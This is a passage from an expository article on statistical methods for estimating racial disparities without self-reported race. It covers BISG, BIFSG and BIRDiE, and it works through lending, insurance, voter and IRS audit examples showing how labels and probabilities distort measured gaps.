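A method that relies on names alone can produce a different pattern. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared the output of several name-based tools with survey answers from 19,924 people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals. Black scholars with a parent who had a PhD were more likely to be labeled Black than those whose parents had not attended college. The opposite was true for Indian scholars.

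Lockhart and colleagues suggest that highly educated Black parents may choose more distinctively Black names, or that Black scholars from less educated families may have harder careers if their names are distinctive, so fewer of them appear in the survey. The sample can't show which explanation is right, but together with Argyle and Barber's results, it suggests that the link between social class and error depends partly on whether the method uses an address.

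The tools' reference data can also fit a population badly. Lockhart and colleagues point out that the category "African American" does not adequately describe how people in Africa are racialised, although African scholars publish in the same journals. Authors also often give only initials, which gives a tool less information. Lockhart and colleagues think more data or better statistics cannot eliminate unequal error rates, because names carry only limited information. A better model can shrink the gaps, as Argyle and Barber's random forest did, but theirs still failed to identify more than a quarter of Black voters in North Carolina as Black.

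Surname changes at marriage make women harder to label than men, and Argyle and Barber found the problem especially severe for minority women. If a Hispanic woman takes her white husband's surname and lives in a mostly white area, both her surname and her address will suggest that she is white.

The inferences are least accurate for Native American and multiracial people. BISG rarely gives either category the highest of its six probabilities. In Argyle and Barber's study, BISG failed to identify more than 99% of voters in the "other" category. BIFSG assigned that label more often in North Carolina, but four out of five people who received it belonged to another group.

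Records made by other means also often misclassify Native Americans. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study covering 24 states and Puerto Rico in which existing datasets misclassified more than 80% of people who reported being American Indian or Alaska Native. Those datasets assigned race by various methods, including imputation, so inference from names accounts for only some of the errors. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates*, a study of claims in Washington state, used BISG but left out the results for Native American and multiracial workers because those estimates were less reliable.

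### Counting by labels and by probabilities

An analyst can estimate how many voters are Black by counting the people labelled Black or by adding up everyone's probability of being Black. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using a commercial voter file that contains both labels and probabilities. It checked the file against the self-reported race of 6.4 million North Carolina voters. The test excluded another 2.3 million voters, about a quarter of the state's file, who had not reported their race.

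Counting each voter as their most likely race undercounted Black voters by 28.2%, or more than 400,000 people, compared with self-reports. It also undercounted Asian voters by 20.1%, Hispanic voters by 14.9% and Native American voters by 32.8%, and overcounted white voters by 10.1%.

Dong and colleagues divided the shortfall in Black voters into two parts. Adding up the probabilities would still have given 16.3% too few Black voters, because the company's model set their probabilities of being Black too low. Turning the probabilities into labels removed a further 11.9%, or about 172,000 people. The total shortfall is larger than the 12% in Xin and colleagues' table, but that study used a different model and only the ZIP codes with the most voters.

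The second part of the error would remain even if the probabilities were perfectly calibrated. Dong and colleagues proved that in this case the overcount of a group r has an upper limit:

share of people labelled r − average P(r) ≤ average of [1 − P(person's actual race)]

The right-hand side measures the model's uncertainty and is zero only if the model gives everyone's actual race a probability of 100%. In the opening example, labels put the "not Black" share at 100% instead of 70%, an overcount of 30 points. The limit is 42 points, because the model gives a probability of 70% to the actual race of 700 borrowers and 30% to that of the other 300.

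Labels tend to overcount whichever group is largest. In every state except Hawaii and New Mexico, counting by label gave fewer voters of colour than adding up the same company's probabilities. Washington, DC, was also an exception. Labels inflated the number of Asian people in Hawaii and Black people in DC, the largest group in each place. Within North Carolina, the distortion was greatest in counties that were already racially unbalanced, so a map of labels makes mostly white areas look even whiter than they are.

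Chasalow and colleagues made the same comparison for Florida, using standard BISG with census blocks. Labels overstated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points. With average probabilities, the estimated white share was 1.4 points too low and the Black share 0.8 points too low. Across five groups, the average error was 2.3 points with labels and 1.0 with average probabilities.

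Florida may be a favourable case, because Decter-Frain found that BISG overestimated the white share of tracts in every other state he tested. Adding up probabilities removes the error caused by labelling, but not any error in the probabilities. It is also less reliable for small areas. When Dasanaike and Imai averaged standard BISG's probabilities within census tracts, the estimated Black share was off by an average of 7.9 percentage points in North Carolina and 4.9 in Florida.

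Some tasks do require labels. For example, a campaign sending a leaflet to Black voters must decide who gets one. Dong and colleagues tested several ways of assigning labels in North Carolina. In the table, the error in group shares is the sum, across the five groups, of the gaps between estimated and self-reported shares.

| How each voter gets a label | Labels that are correct | Error in group shares |
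|---|---|---|
| Most likely race | 84.4% | 15.0 points |
| Most likely race, only if its probability is at least 80% | 92.8% | 35.2 points |
| Random draw according to the probabilities | 77.6% | 7.4 points |
| Labels chosen to match the summed probabilities | 84.1% | 7.4 points |
| The same, matched within each county | 83.4% | 7.4 points |

Of the methods compared, the 80% cutoff gives the most accurate labels but distorts the state's racial makeup the most. It leaves 32% of voters without a label, and those it does label are disproportionately white.

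A random draw labels a voter with a 30% chance of being Black as Black 30% of the time. The totals then match the summed probabilities, but many individual labels are wrong when they could have been right. The matching method gets the same totals by choosing all the labels together. If two voters each have a 50% chance of being Black, it labels one of them Black and the other white. Among the sets of labels with the right totals, it picks the one with the highest expected accuracy. In North Carolina, its accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points lower than when each voter was labeled with their most likely race.

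Matched labels still depend on the quality of the probabilities. In the opening example, where every borrower has the same 30% chance, the method would label 300 borrowers Black with no basis for choosing which ones. Matching only the statewide total can also make geographic patterns less accurate, because most of the voters the method labels Black live in counties with many Black residents. Matching county by county avoids this but slightly reduces accuracy.

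Researchers still use both ways of counting. The medical-debt study assigned each borrower their most likely race and broke ties at random for 2,752 people. The workers' compensation study added up the probabilities, on the grounds that BISG's designers did not intend it to assign a race to individual records.

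## How a proxy distorts a measured disparity

Most auditors who estimate race want to compare outcomes across groups, such as the share of applicants a lender turns down. For these comparisons, the number of people a proxy assigns to the wrong race matters less than whether their outcomes are unusual, so two proxies with the same error rate can distort the same disparity in opposite directions.

### Two ways to compute a disparity

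Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, analysed two methods. The threshold estimator gives a hard label to everyone whose race probability for some group exceeds a cutoff, leaves out everyone else, and compares the average outcomes of the labelled groups. The weighted estimator uses no labels and counts each person in every group in proportion to their race probabilities. An applicant with a 70% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a person in the Black average and 0.3 of a person in the others. For a group r, the estimated denial rate is

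Σ [P(r) × Y] ÷ Σ P(r)

where Y is 1 if the lender denied the applicant and 0 if not, and both sums cover all applicants.

Many researchers instead label everyone with their most likely race. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer point out in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) that Chen and colleagues' results for the threshold estimator apply to any method that replaces a person's race with a label.

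### One set of records, four possible disparities

Suppose a lender receives equal numbers of applications from two neighbourhoods. In neighbourhood A, 80% of applicants are Black and the lender denies 30% of all applicants. In neighbourhood B, 20% are Black and the lender denies 10% of all applicants. The other applicants are white. An auditor who knows only where each applicant lives assigns everyone in A an 80% probability of being Black and everyone in B a 20% probability. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

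With a cutoff of 50%, the threshold estimator classifies everyone in A as Black and everyone in B as white, so the gap in denial rates is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points. The weighted estimator gives a Black denial rate of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26% and a white rate of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14%, a gap of 12 percentage points.

The true gap also depends on how the lender treats Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood, which the auditor's records do not show. The table gives four possibilities. In each, the lender denies 30% of all applicants in A and 10% in B.

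| Black denial rate minus white rate, within each neighbourhood | A: Black, white | B: Black, white | True gap | Threshold estimator | Weighted estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 points | 28%, 38% | 2%, 12% | 5.6 | 20 | 12 |
| 0 | 30%, 30% | 10%, 10% | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| +10 points | 32%, 22% | 18%, 8% | 18.4 | 20 | 12 |
| +20 points | 34%, 14% | 26%, 6% | 24.8 | 20 | 12 |

If denial depends only on neighbourhood, the true gap is 12 points and the weighted estimator is exactly right. If the lender also denies Black applicants at a rate 10 points higher than white applicants from the same neighbourhood, the overall denial rates are 0.8 × 32 + 0.2 × 18 = 29.2% for Black applicants and 0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 8 = 10.8% for white applicants. The true gap is 18.4 points, and the threshold estimator is closer to it than the weighted estimator.

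The auditor cannot determine from the records which row is true. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) showed in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that this problem is general, and that proxies alone are usually not enough to determine a single value for a disparity.

### When the weighted estimator is wrong

The weighted estimator treats applicants from the same neighbourhood as interchangeable, so it misses any difference between Black and white neighbours. Chen and colleagues proved that, with accurate probabilities and a large sample, its error in a group's average is

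−(average covariance between group membership and the outcome, among people with the same proxy information) ÷ (the group's share of the population)

Covariance measures how much two things vary together. In the third row of the table, the covariance between being Black and being denied is 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6 points in A, and the same in B. Half of all applicants are Black, so the estimated Black denial rate is 1.6 ÷ 0.5 = 3.2 points too low. The estimated white rate is 3.2 points too high, and together these errors account for the 6.4 points missing from the gap.

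The weighted estimator therefore understates a gap when members of the worse-off group do worse than other people with the same proxy information, which for BISG means the same surname and address. A lender that discriminates against Black applicants creates this pattern, so the weighted estimator will tend to understate the disparity in the cases that most concern a regulator. Even without discrimination, the estimate will be too low if Black applicants have less wealth than their white neighbours and the lender takes wealth into account.

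Chen and colleagues note that the error disappears when a decision depends only on the information used to estimate race, as when a formula sets prices by ZIP code and the auditor estimates race from ZIP codes. Fisher and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic for most lending because race is linked to approval through economic differences that surname and location do not fully capture.

### Why labels can shrink a gap or enlarge it

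The threshold estimator has two sources of error. Chen and colleagues' formula for its error in a group's average simplifies to

(1 − precision) × D₁ − (1 − recall) × D₂

D₁ is the average outcome of people wrongly labelled as members of the group, minus the average outcome of correctly labelled members. D₂ is the average outcome of members who were not labelled as such, including those with no label, minus the average outcome of correctly labelled members.

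In the two neighbourhoods, precision and recall are both 80%. If denial depends only on place, the white applicants wrongly labelled Black have the same denial rate as the Black applicants who live near them, so D₁ is zero. The Black applicants wrongly labelled white live in B, where the denial rate is 20 points lower, so D₂ is −20. This makes the estimated Black denial rate 0.2 × 20 = 4 points too high. The estimated white rate is 4 points too low for the same reason, so the estimated gap is 20 points when the true gap is 12.

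When Black applicants also have a denial rate 10 points higher within each neighbourhood, D₁ is −10 and D₂ is −14. The threshold estimator's error in the Black rate is then −2 + 2.8 = 0.8 points, which is small only because the two larger errors nearly cancel.

Mislabelling that is unrelated to the outcome always shrinks a gap between two groups, provided the labels are better than random. Let b and w be the true denial rates of Black and white applicants, and let p and q be the precision of the Black and white labels. If the mislabelled people are typical of their own race, then

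average for people labelled Black = p × b + (1 − p) × w

average for people labelled white = q × w + (1 − q) × b

measured gap = (p + q − 1) × (b − w)

When both labels have 80% precision and the errors are random, the measured gap is 60% of the true one. Swapping the labels of a random fifth of each group would therefore make a true gap of 12 points appear as 7.2. Labelling by neighbourhood also mislabels a fifth of each group, but it makes the same gap appear as 20 points.

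Chasalow and colleagues derive the same shrinkage within a single place. They assume that people of the same race in that place have the same average outcome whatever their surname. Labelling each person with the more likely of two races then reduces the measured gap there by a fraction equal to the sum of the two mislabelling rates. Their derivation already assumes perfectly accurate probabilities, so a better proxy would remove the error only if it identified everyone's race with certainty.

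When the data cover several places, the labels also sort people by neighbourhood. Argyle and Barber found that the people BISG labels Black live in poorer areas than Black people as a whole. This widens the measured gap in any outcome that depends on income. The measured gap is too large if this sorting outweighs the shrinkage and too small otherwise.

A higher cutoff usually increases the relative influence of sorting, because it raises precision, which reduces the weight on D₁, and lowers recall, which increases the weight on D₂.

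### Mortgage applications: a gap that depends on the cutoff

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record applicants' race. The public file has no names, so they used the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract as the proxy.

The threshold estimator overstated the Black–white and Hispanic–white gaps in loan approval. The Black and Hispanic applicants it labelled correctly lived in tracts where their own group predominated, and lenders approved them less often than they approved other Black and Hispanic applicants. The overstatement tended to grow with the cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

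The weighted estimator understated both gaps because most people in the data lived in tracts where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

The results for Asian applicants were different. The threshold estimator could overstate or understate the Asian–white gap, and the weighted estimator understated it only slightly. Chen and colleagues attribute these results to Asian applicants living in more mixed areas and differing less from white applicants in economic status.

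A 50% cutoff gave a smaller error than a 90% cutoff in this test, but Chen and colleagues warn against adopting it for that reason. The error was smaller because two opposing errors happened to offset each other, which may not happen in other data. Without self-reported race, an auditor cannot find the best cutoff.

Baines and Courchane (2014) and Zhang (2016) had earlier found that BISG exaggerated disparities in mortgage data, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the main reason is sorting by neighbourhood. Their test supports this explanation, but because their proxy left out surnames, it does not show how much of BISG's overstatement comes from sorting.

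### Small-business loans: a gap 43% too small

Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found an error in the other direction. They studied small firms' applications through Lendio, an online loan marketplace, between 2017 and 2019. The data did not include race, so they used software to classify applicants as Black or non-Black from photographs, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and then checked the results by hand. The table compares approval rates using this measure with those using BISG.

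| Source of race | Black applicants approved | Non-Black applicants approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 6.2% | 8.5% | 2.3 points |
| BISG | 7.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 points |

The BISG gap is 43% smaller. Fisher and colleagues cite this figure as an example of bias in the weighted estimator. Greenwald and colleagues used labels, but they drew each one at random according to the applicant's BISG probabilities, which on average gives the same result as the weighted estimator.

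Approval rates for the four combinations of photograph and BISG label show where the missing part of the gap went:

- Black by both measures: 5.6%
- Black by photograph only: 6.7%
- Black by BISG only: 8.7%
- Black by neither: 8.5%

Lenders approved the non-Black applicants whom BISG labelled Black about as often as other non-Black applicants, so including them raised the apparent Black approval rate. Their approval rate was 3.1 points higher than that of applicants correctly labelled Black. Leaving out the Black applicants whom BISG missed had the opposite effect, because their approval rate was 1.1 points higher than that of the Black applicants it identified. The first effect was larger, so BISG made the gap look smaller than it was.

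BISG's errors were also related to income and education in a larger sample of Paycheck Protection Program borrowers. Greenwald and colleagues looked at people classified as Black from a photograph, by BISG or by both. Those with a postgraduate degree were 5 percentage points more likely to be Black borrowers whom BISG had missed, and 10 points less likely to be people it had wrongly labelled Black.

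The benchmark for the 43% figure is apparent race in a photograph, not self-reported race, though the two correlated at 0.87 among the Paycheck Protection Program borrowers. Greenwald and colleagues could classify only 11,190 of about 161,000 firms this way, because most owners had no LinkedIn profile that clearly matched the application. They also had no measure of credit risk, so even the 2.3-point gap does not by itself show discrimination.

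They also argue that a regulator's use of BISG can change how lenders behave. A lender that knows how the regulator estimates race has a reason to approve non-Black applicants whose surnames and addresses suggest they are Black. It gets little regulatory benefit from approving Black applicants whom BISG misses. In a model fitted to the Lendio data, the true gap without regulation is 4.4 points. When the regulator forces the gap measured with BISG to zero, about a quarter of the true gap remains.

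The evidence that lenders do this is weak. In the same model, BISG understates the gap even without regulation, at 3.6 points instead of 4.4, so the understatement in the Lendio data could arise without strategic behaviour. Greenwald and colleagues also found that BISG tended to make banks look better than online lenders. This could be a response to regulation, since banks face more of it, but it could also arise because online lenders may serve better-off Black borrowers, whom BISG is more likely to miss.

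### Car-insurance premiums: a gap 29% too large

Xin and colleagues took the 1.85 million North Carolina voters they had labelled with BIFSG and gave each one the average monthly car-insurance premium quoted for the voter's ZIP code, age group and gender. The quotes are for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so they do not show what Black drivers actually pay. They are a good test of the method because race can be related to them only through place, age and gender, much as race affects denial only through place in the second row of the earlier table.

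The table shows how much higher each group's premium is than the white average, in dollars a month. The controls are age group, gender, and the ZIP code's median family income, poverty rate and unemployment rate.

| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | BIFSG labels | Self-reported race, with controls | BIFSG labels, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
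| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

The "mixing alone" column shows what would happen if the labelling errors were unrelated to premiums. To calculate it, Xin and colleagues gave each voter the average premium of their self-reported group, then compared the averages by BIFSG label. About 22% of the voters labelled Black are white, which lowers the average for that label to $2.08 above the true white average. About 11% of the voters labelled white are Black, and together with smaller numbers from other groups they raise the average for the white label by $0.37, so the gap between the two labels shrinks to $1.71.

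With the actual premiums, the gap is $3.42, twice as large as mixing alone would produce and 29% larger than with self-reported race. This is because BIFSG is more likely to label people Black in ZIP codes with many Black residents, where premiums are higher. The controls reduce both figures, but the Black gap is still 31% too large.

Xin and colleagues measured this sorting across the 100 ZIP codes in the data. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond the number expected from the overall Black share, BIFSG's error shifted by about 22 people towards overcounting. The paper's formula gives this error the opposite sign, but the reported averages fit only the direction given here. Errors that racial makeup and economic conditions did not explain were also correlated with premiums.

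The paper also contains a proof that mislabelling reduces the differences between groups when the errors between each pair of groups are equal in number. Xin and colleagues treat their Black–white errors as roughly meeting this condition, although 140,072 went one way and 82,036 the other. The shrinkage in the "mixing alone" column follows directly from the counts and does not depend on the proof. But neither the proof nor that column accounts for errors that are related to the outcome, which can occur in a real audit. The Black–white result was too large, so an auditor who concluded from the paper that proxies shrink disparities would misread it.

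The paper reports results only for labels. The premiums depend heavily on ZIP code, which BIFSG uses to estimate race, so Chen and colleagues' theory suggests that the weighted estimator would have been more accurate here if BIFSG's probabilities were well calibrated.

### Seven methods on the same loans

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez compared seven methods on 267,212 Paycheck Protection Program loans. The outcome they measured was whether a financial-technology ("fintech") lender made the loan. Their counts by self-reported race imply that fintech lenders made 37.5% of the loans to Black borrowers, 30.2% of those to Asian borrowers, 26.5% of those to Hispanic borrowers and 8.8% of those to white borrowers.

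Six of the methods estimate race directly: surname alone, ZIP code alone, BISG, BIFSG, Zest Race Predictor and NamePrism. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez gave each borrower the most likely race under each of these methods. The seventh, BIRDiE, adjusts the disparity and does not label individuals.

Of the six methods, BIFSG classified people best on all three of the study's overall scores. The table shows how it ranked among all seven methods at estimating each gap.

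| Gap in fintech share | True gap | Most accurate method | BIFSG's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus white | 28.6 points | BIRDiE | 3rd |
| Asian minus white | 21.4 points | BIFSG | 1st |
| Hispanic minus white | 17.6 points | ZIP code alone | 7th |
| Black minus Hispanic | 11.0 points | NamePrism | 7th |
| Black minus Asian | 7.3 points | NamePrism | 5th |
| Asian minus Hispanic | 3.7 points | Surname alone | 6th |

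NamePrism was the worst at identifying Black borrowers and labelled only 3% of the sample Black, when the true share was 24%. It still gave the most accurate estimates of two gaps involving Black borrowers. Its errors probably happened to offset each other, so this result is a poor reason to choose NamePrism for another dataset.

Some methods got the direction of a gap wrong. BISG, BIFSG and Zest Race Predictor indicated that Hispanic borrowers used fintech lenders more than Asian borrowers did, when they actually used them less. That gap is small, so a modest error could reverse it, but BIFSG also reversed the 11-point gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers.

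Mislabelling unrelated to the outcome can reverse a gap when there are three groups, whereas with only two it can do so only if the labels are worse than random. Suppose that 40% of the borrowers labelled Black are really white, that every borrower labelled Hispanic is Hispanic, and that the errors are unrelated to the type of lender. The average for borrowers labelled Black would be 0.6 × 37.5 + 0.4 × 8.8 = 26.0%, just below the Hispanic figure of 26.5%. A comparison between two minority groups can therefore be misleading when one label includes a much larger share of white people than the other.

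This cannot fully explain BIFSG's results, because mislabeling white borrowers as Hispanic would also shrink the Hispanic–white gap, and BIFSG overstated that gap by more than 40%. Some of its errors were therefore almost certainly related to the type of lender, perhaps because fintech lending was more common in the areas where BIFSG tends to label people Hispanic. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez do not trace the cause.

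Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez contrast these reversals with a 2022 study of ride-hailing data by Rieke and colleagues, in which estimated race reliably gave the right direction for disparities. The two findings are compatible because the size of the true gap and the relation between errors and outcomes vary between datasets. They tested the six direct methods only with labels, so their comparison cannot separate errors in the probabilities from errors added by converting them to labels.

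## Estimating a disparity when nobody's race is known

An auditor may know how many applicants in a neighbourhood are Black and how many the lender denied, but still not know how many of the denied applicants are Black. The auditor can either work out every number consistent with the records or add an assumption that narrows the possibilities.

### What the records allow without assumptions

Suppose 100 people apply from each neighbourhood in the earlier example. In A, 80 are Black and the lender denies 30 of the 100. In B, 20 are Black and the lender denies 10 of the 100. The Black-white gap in denial rates is smallest if as many of the denied applicants as possible are white, and largest if they are all Black.

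| | Black applicants denied | White applicants denied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap: A | 10 of 80 | 20 of 20 | |
| Smallest gap: B | 0 of 20 | 10 of 80 | |
| Smallest gap: total | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | −20 points |
| Largest gap: A | 30 of 80 | 0 of 20 | |
| Largest gap: B | 10 of 20 | 0 of 80 | |
| Largest gap: total | 40 of 100 | 0 of 100 | +40 points |

In the first case, the lender denies every white applicant in A and still has 10 denials left, which must go to Black applicants. The true gap could be anywhere from −20 to +40 points.

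Kallus and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general formula. Among people with the same proxy information, the share of denied applicants who are Black is at least

max{0, 1 − [1 − P(Black)] ÷ P(denied)}

and at most

min{1, P(Black) ÷ P(denied)}

In A, the lower limit is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or one third, and the upper limit is 1. Adding up the results for every combination of surname and place gives the limits for the whole file. These limits are as tight as the data permit, because every gap between them fits the records equally well, and more applicants would not narrow them. They also depend on the race probabilities being correct, so a proxy that is badly calibrated for the lender's customers can produce limits that exclude the true gap.

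A better proxy narrows the range of possible gaps. If A were 98% Black and B 2% Black, with their denial rates unchanged, the gap would have to be between 16 and 24 points. The auditor could then be sure that the lender denied Black applicants more often, without knowing any individual's race. The range also shrinks if the proxy information predicts the decision, as when a lender approves nearly everyone in some places and almost no one in others.

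Names and addresses are rarely that informative. Kallus and colleagues found quite large ranges for mortgage lending when they used location or income as the proxy. They then assumed that applicants with similar incomes and the same loan outcome have a similar racial makeup, but this narrowed the income-based range only slightly. The ranges were small in a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data predicted race very well.

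### Bracketing the racial gap in US tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. It used BIFSG, with census block groups as the geography, to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black.

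The limits of Kallus and colleagues were too wide here to show even whether Black taxpayers were audited more or less often than others. Because the IRS audited only 0.54% of taxpayers, nearly any group of people who share a name and neighbourhood could contain enough Black taxpayers, or enough others, to account for all of the group's audits.

Elzayn and colleagues therefore used two estimators that err in opposite directions under conditions they considered plausible. One is the weighted estimator. The other is a linear regression of the outcome on the probability of being Black, extrapolated to compare a probability of 0% with one of 100%. In the lending example, moving from B to A raises the probability of being Black by 60 points and the denial rate by 20 points, so the regression gives a gap of 20 ÷ 0.6 = 33.3 points. The weighted estimator gives a gap of 12 points.

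If the race probabilities are accurate, the two errors are

weighted estimate = true gap − average Cov(outcome, race | probability) ÷ Var(race)

regression estimate = true gap + average Cov(outcome, probability | race) ÷ Var(probability)

Cov and Var stand for covariance and variance, and race is 1 for Black people and 0 for everyone else. The true gap lies between the two estimates if both covariances are positive or zero, which for tax audits means that

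- among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black taxpayers at least as often as others, on average;
- among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS audits those with a higher estimated probability of being Black at least as often as those with a lower one, on average.

In the lending example, if the lender denies Black applicants at a rate 10 points higher than their white neighbours, the true gap is 18.4 points, which is inside the bracket of 12 to 33.3 points. If the lender instead favours Black applicants over their neighbours by 10 points, the true gap is 5.6 points, which is outside the bracket because the first condition fails.

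Both conditions involve taxpayers' actual race, so the tax records alone cannot confirm them. Elzayn and colleagues matched some of the taxpayers to other administrative records that included self-reported race, and found evidence that the conditions held among them. The national estimate assumes that the unmatched taxpayers are similar.

The audit rate for Black taxpayers was an estimated 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for everyone else, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. Results for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar. The width of this range depends on the proxy. When the proxy's probabilities are calibrated, the lower estimate divided by the upper one equals the share of the variation in race that the proxy captures. That share is 36% in the lending example, and the tax estimates imply about 60%.

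Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low-income workers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants of every race more often than most taxpayers. This does not fully explain the gap, because even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others.

The selection process doesn't use race, so Elzayn and colleagues tested whether the disparity came from what the process was designed to find. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers to simulate other ways of selecting returns. A simulated process designed to find overclaimed credits, like the IRS's main programme for EITC claimants, selected Black claimants more often than other claimants. One designed to find the largest total underpayments of tax selected them less often. The people with the largest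 underpayments had hidden business income and were disproportionately not Black. Returns from Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules on which children a taxpayer can claim.

### BIRDiE: using surnames to separate race from place

A range may be too wide for an auditor who needs a single figure. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024) obtain one in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, using Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE). The method assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place, so a white applicant named Smith is as likely to be denied as a white neighbour named Thomas.

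Unlike the weighted estimator, BIRDiE allows Black and white people with the same surname and place to have different outcomes.

Suppose that in neighbourhood A, 90% of applicants with surname X are Black and the lender denies 31% of them. Of those with surname Y, 70% are Black and the lender denies 29%. If b and w are the denial rates for Black and white applicants in A, then

0.9b + 0.1w = 31

0.7b + 0.3w = 29

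Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.2(b − w) = 2, so the gap within the neighbourhood is 10 percentage points. Solving for each rate gives 32% for Black applicants and 22% for white applicants. This gap can be calculated by comparing the two surnames, but not from the neighbourhood totals alone.

If surnames in B also point to a 10-point gap, combining the two neighbourhoods gives the correct overall gap of 18.4 points.

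The general equation, for each surname in each place, is

P(outcome | surname, place) = Σ [P(outcome | race, place) × P(race | surname, place)]

The left side comes from the lender's records and the last term from BISG. The unknowns are the outcome rates for each race. There are far more surnames than races, so there are usually more than enough equations. But the surnames must differ in racial makeup. If X and Y were both 80% Black, comparing them would not help us estimate the disparity.

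Ordinary least squares can solve these equations, but small samples may produce impossible answers. If chance moved the denial rates for X and Y to 35% and 25%, the solution would be 40% for Black applicants and −10% for white applicants. BIRDiE avoids this with a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0% and 100%. For large files, it works as follows:

1. BISG gives each person a set of race probabilities.
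2. The analyst decides how outcome rates for each race can vary by place. They can be the same everywhere, separate for each place, or partly pooled, so that places with little data borrow information from the rest. McCartan and colleagues recommend partial pooling.
3. The computer starts with provisional outcome rates and uses Bayes' rule to update each person's race probabilities in light of their outcome.
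4. It recalculates the outcome rates from the updated probabilities.
5. It repeats the third and fourth steps until the rates settle.

With the final rates for A, the probability that an applicant named Y is Black rises from 70% to 77% if the lender denied the applicant and falls to 67% if the lender approved them. These updated probabilities reflect the link between race and outcome that the original ones missed, so applying the weighted estimator to them gives the same result as BIRDiE.

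### The North Carolina test

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters with self-reported race. The outcome was party registration, and the table shows how much more often Black voters registered as Democrats than white voters did.

| Method | Gap in Democratic registration |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 points |
| BIRDiE, partly pooled | 48.5 points |
| BIRDiE, separate rates for each census tract | 47.9 points |
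| Most likely race | 32.5 points |
| Weighted estimator | 24.1 points |

BIRDiE removed about 80% of the weighted estimator's error, though it still missed 6 points of the gap. It improved the estimates for Black and white voters most. For Hispanic, Asian and Native American voters, all the methods did about equally well.

BISG labelled 76.2% of voters correctly when it used their counties and 79.6% when it used their census blocks, but BIRDiE's estimates of party registration were only slightly better with blocks. McCartan and colleagues conclude that calibration matters more than correct labels. They also point out that this helps privacy, since an analyst who needs only a disparity has less reason to collect detailed personal data.

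They then applied BIRDiE to a 10% sample of 2019 tax returns, about 17 million, to estimate who claims the US tax deduction for mortgage interest. They estimated that 10.6% of white filers claimed it, compared with 6.5% of Black filers, 4.6% of Hispanic filers and about 12% of Asian filers. Lower rates of home ownership with a mortgage could explain the figure for Black filers but not the one for Hispanic filers. The tax records have no self-reported race to check these estimates against. The Asian estimate is the most doubtful because Asian surnames often violate BIRDiE's main assumption.

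### When surnames carry more than race

An Asian surname often indicates the country a family came from, and income, occupation and banking habits differ between Indian, Korean and Vietnamese Americans. Surnames may therefore be related to outcomes even among Asian neighbours, although BIRDiE assumes they are not.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose 10% of white borrowers in a town use online lenders, compared with 20% of Indian borrowers and 40% of Korean borrowers. Borrowers with one surname are 95% Indian and 5% white, and those with another are 55% Korean and 45% white. The shares using online lenders are then 19.5% for the first surname and 26.5% for the second. BIRDiE groups Indian and Korean borrowers together as Asian, and the first surname has the higher Asian share. With these two surnames, it would therefore estimate that Asian borrowers use online lenders *less* than white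 borrowers, even though both Asian groups use them more.

Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez suspect a milder form of this problem in their small-business loans. BIRDiE was the most accurate method for the Black–white gap but ranked fourth of seven for each of the three gaps involving Asian borrowers. They attribute this to country of origin, though they did not test that explanation directly.

A partial remedy is to sort surnames by likely origin and estimate outcomes separately within each group. BIRDiE then only has to assume that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, place and origin group. McCartan and colleagues tried this in North Carolina with nine groups, based mainly on birthplaces in the 1930 census. Surname group was still related to party after they accounted for race and place, but most correlations were only about 0.01. Adding the groups changed the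 estimated registration rates by 1 percentage point on average and 3.6 at most. These small changes are reassuring for party registration in a group of voters that is 71% white and 21% Black, but they are little evidence about lending to Asian Americans.

Discrimination based on names also breaks the assumption. If a manager rejects applicants because their surnames sound Hispanic, surnames affect the outcome directly. The weighted estimator may be better in this case, provided the manager infers race only from names and addresses and the auditor's proxy uses the same information. First names are a bigger problem for BIRDiE than surnames, because parents choose them in ways that can reflect income and education.

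### Regression on race probabilities

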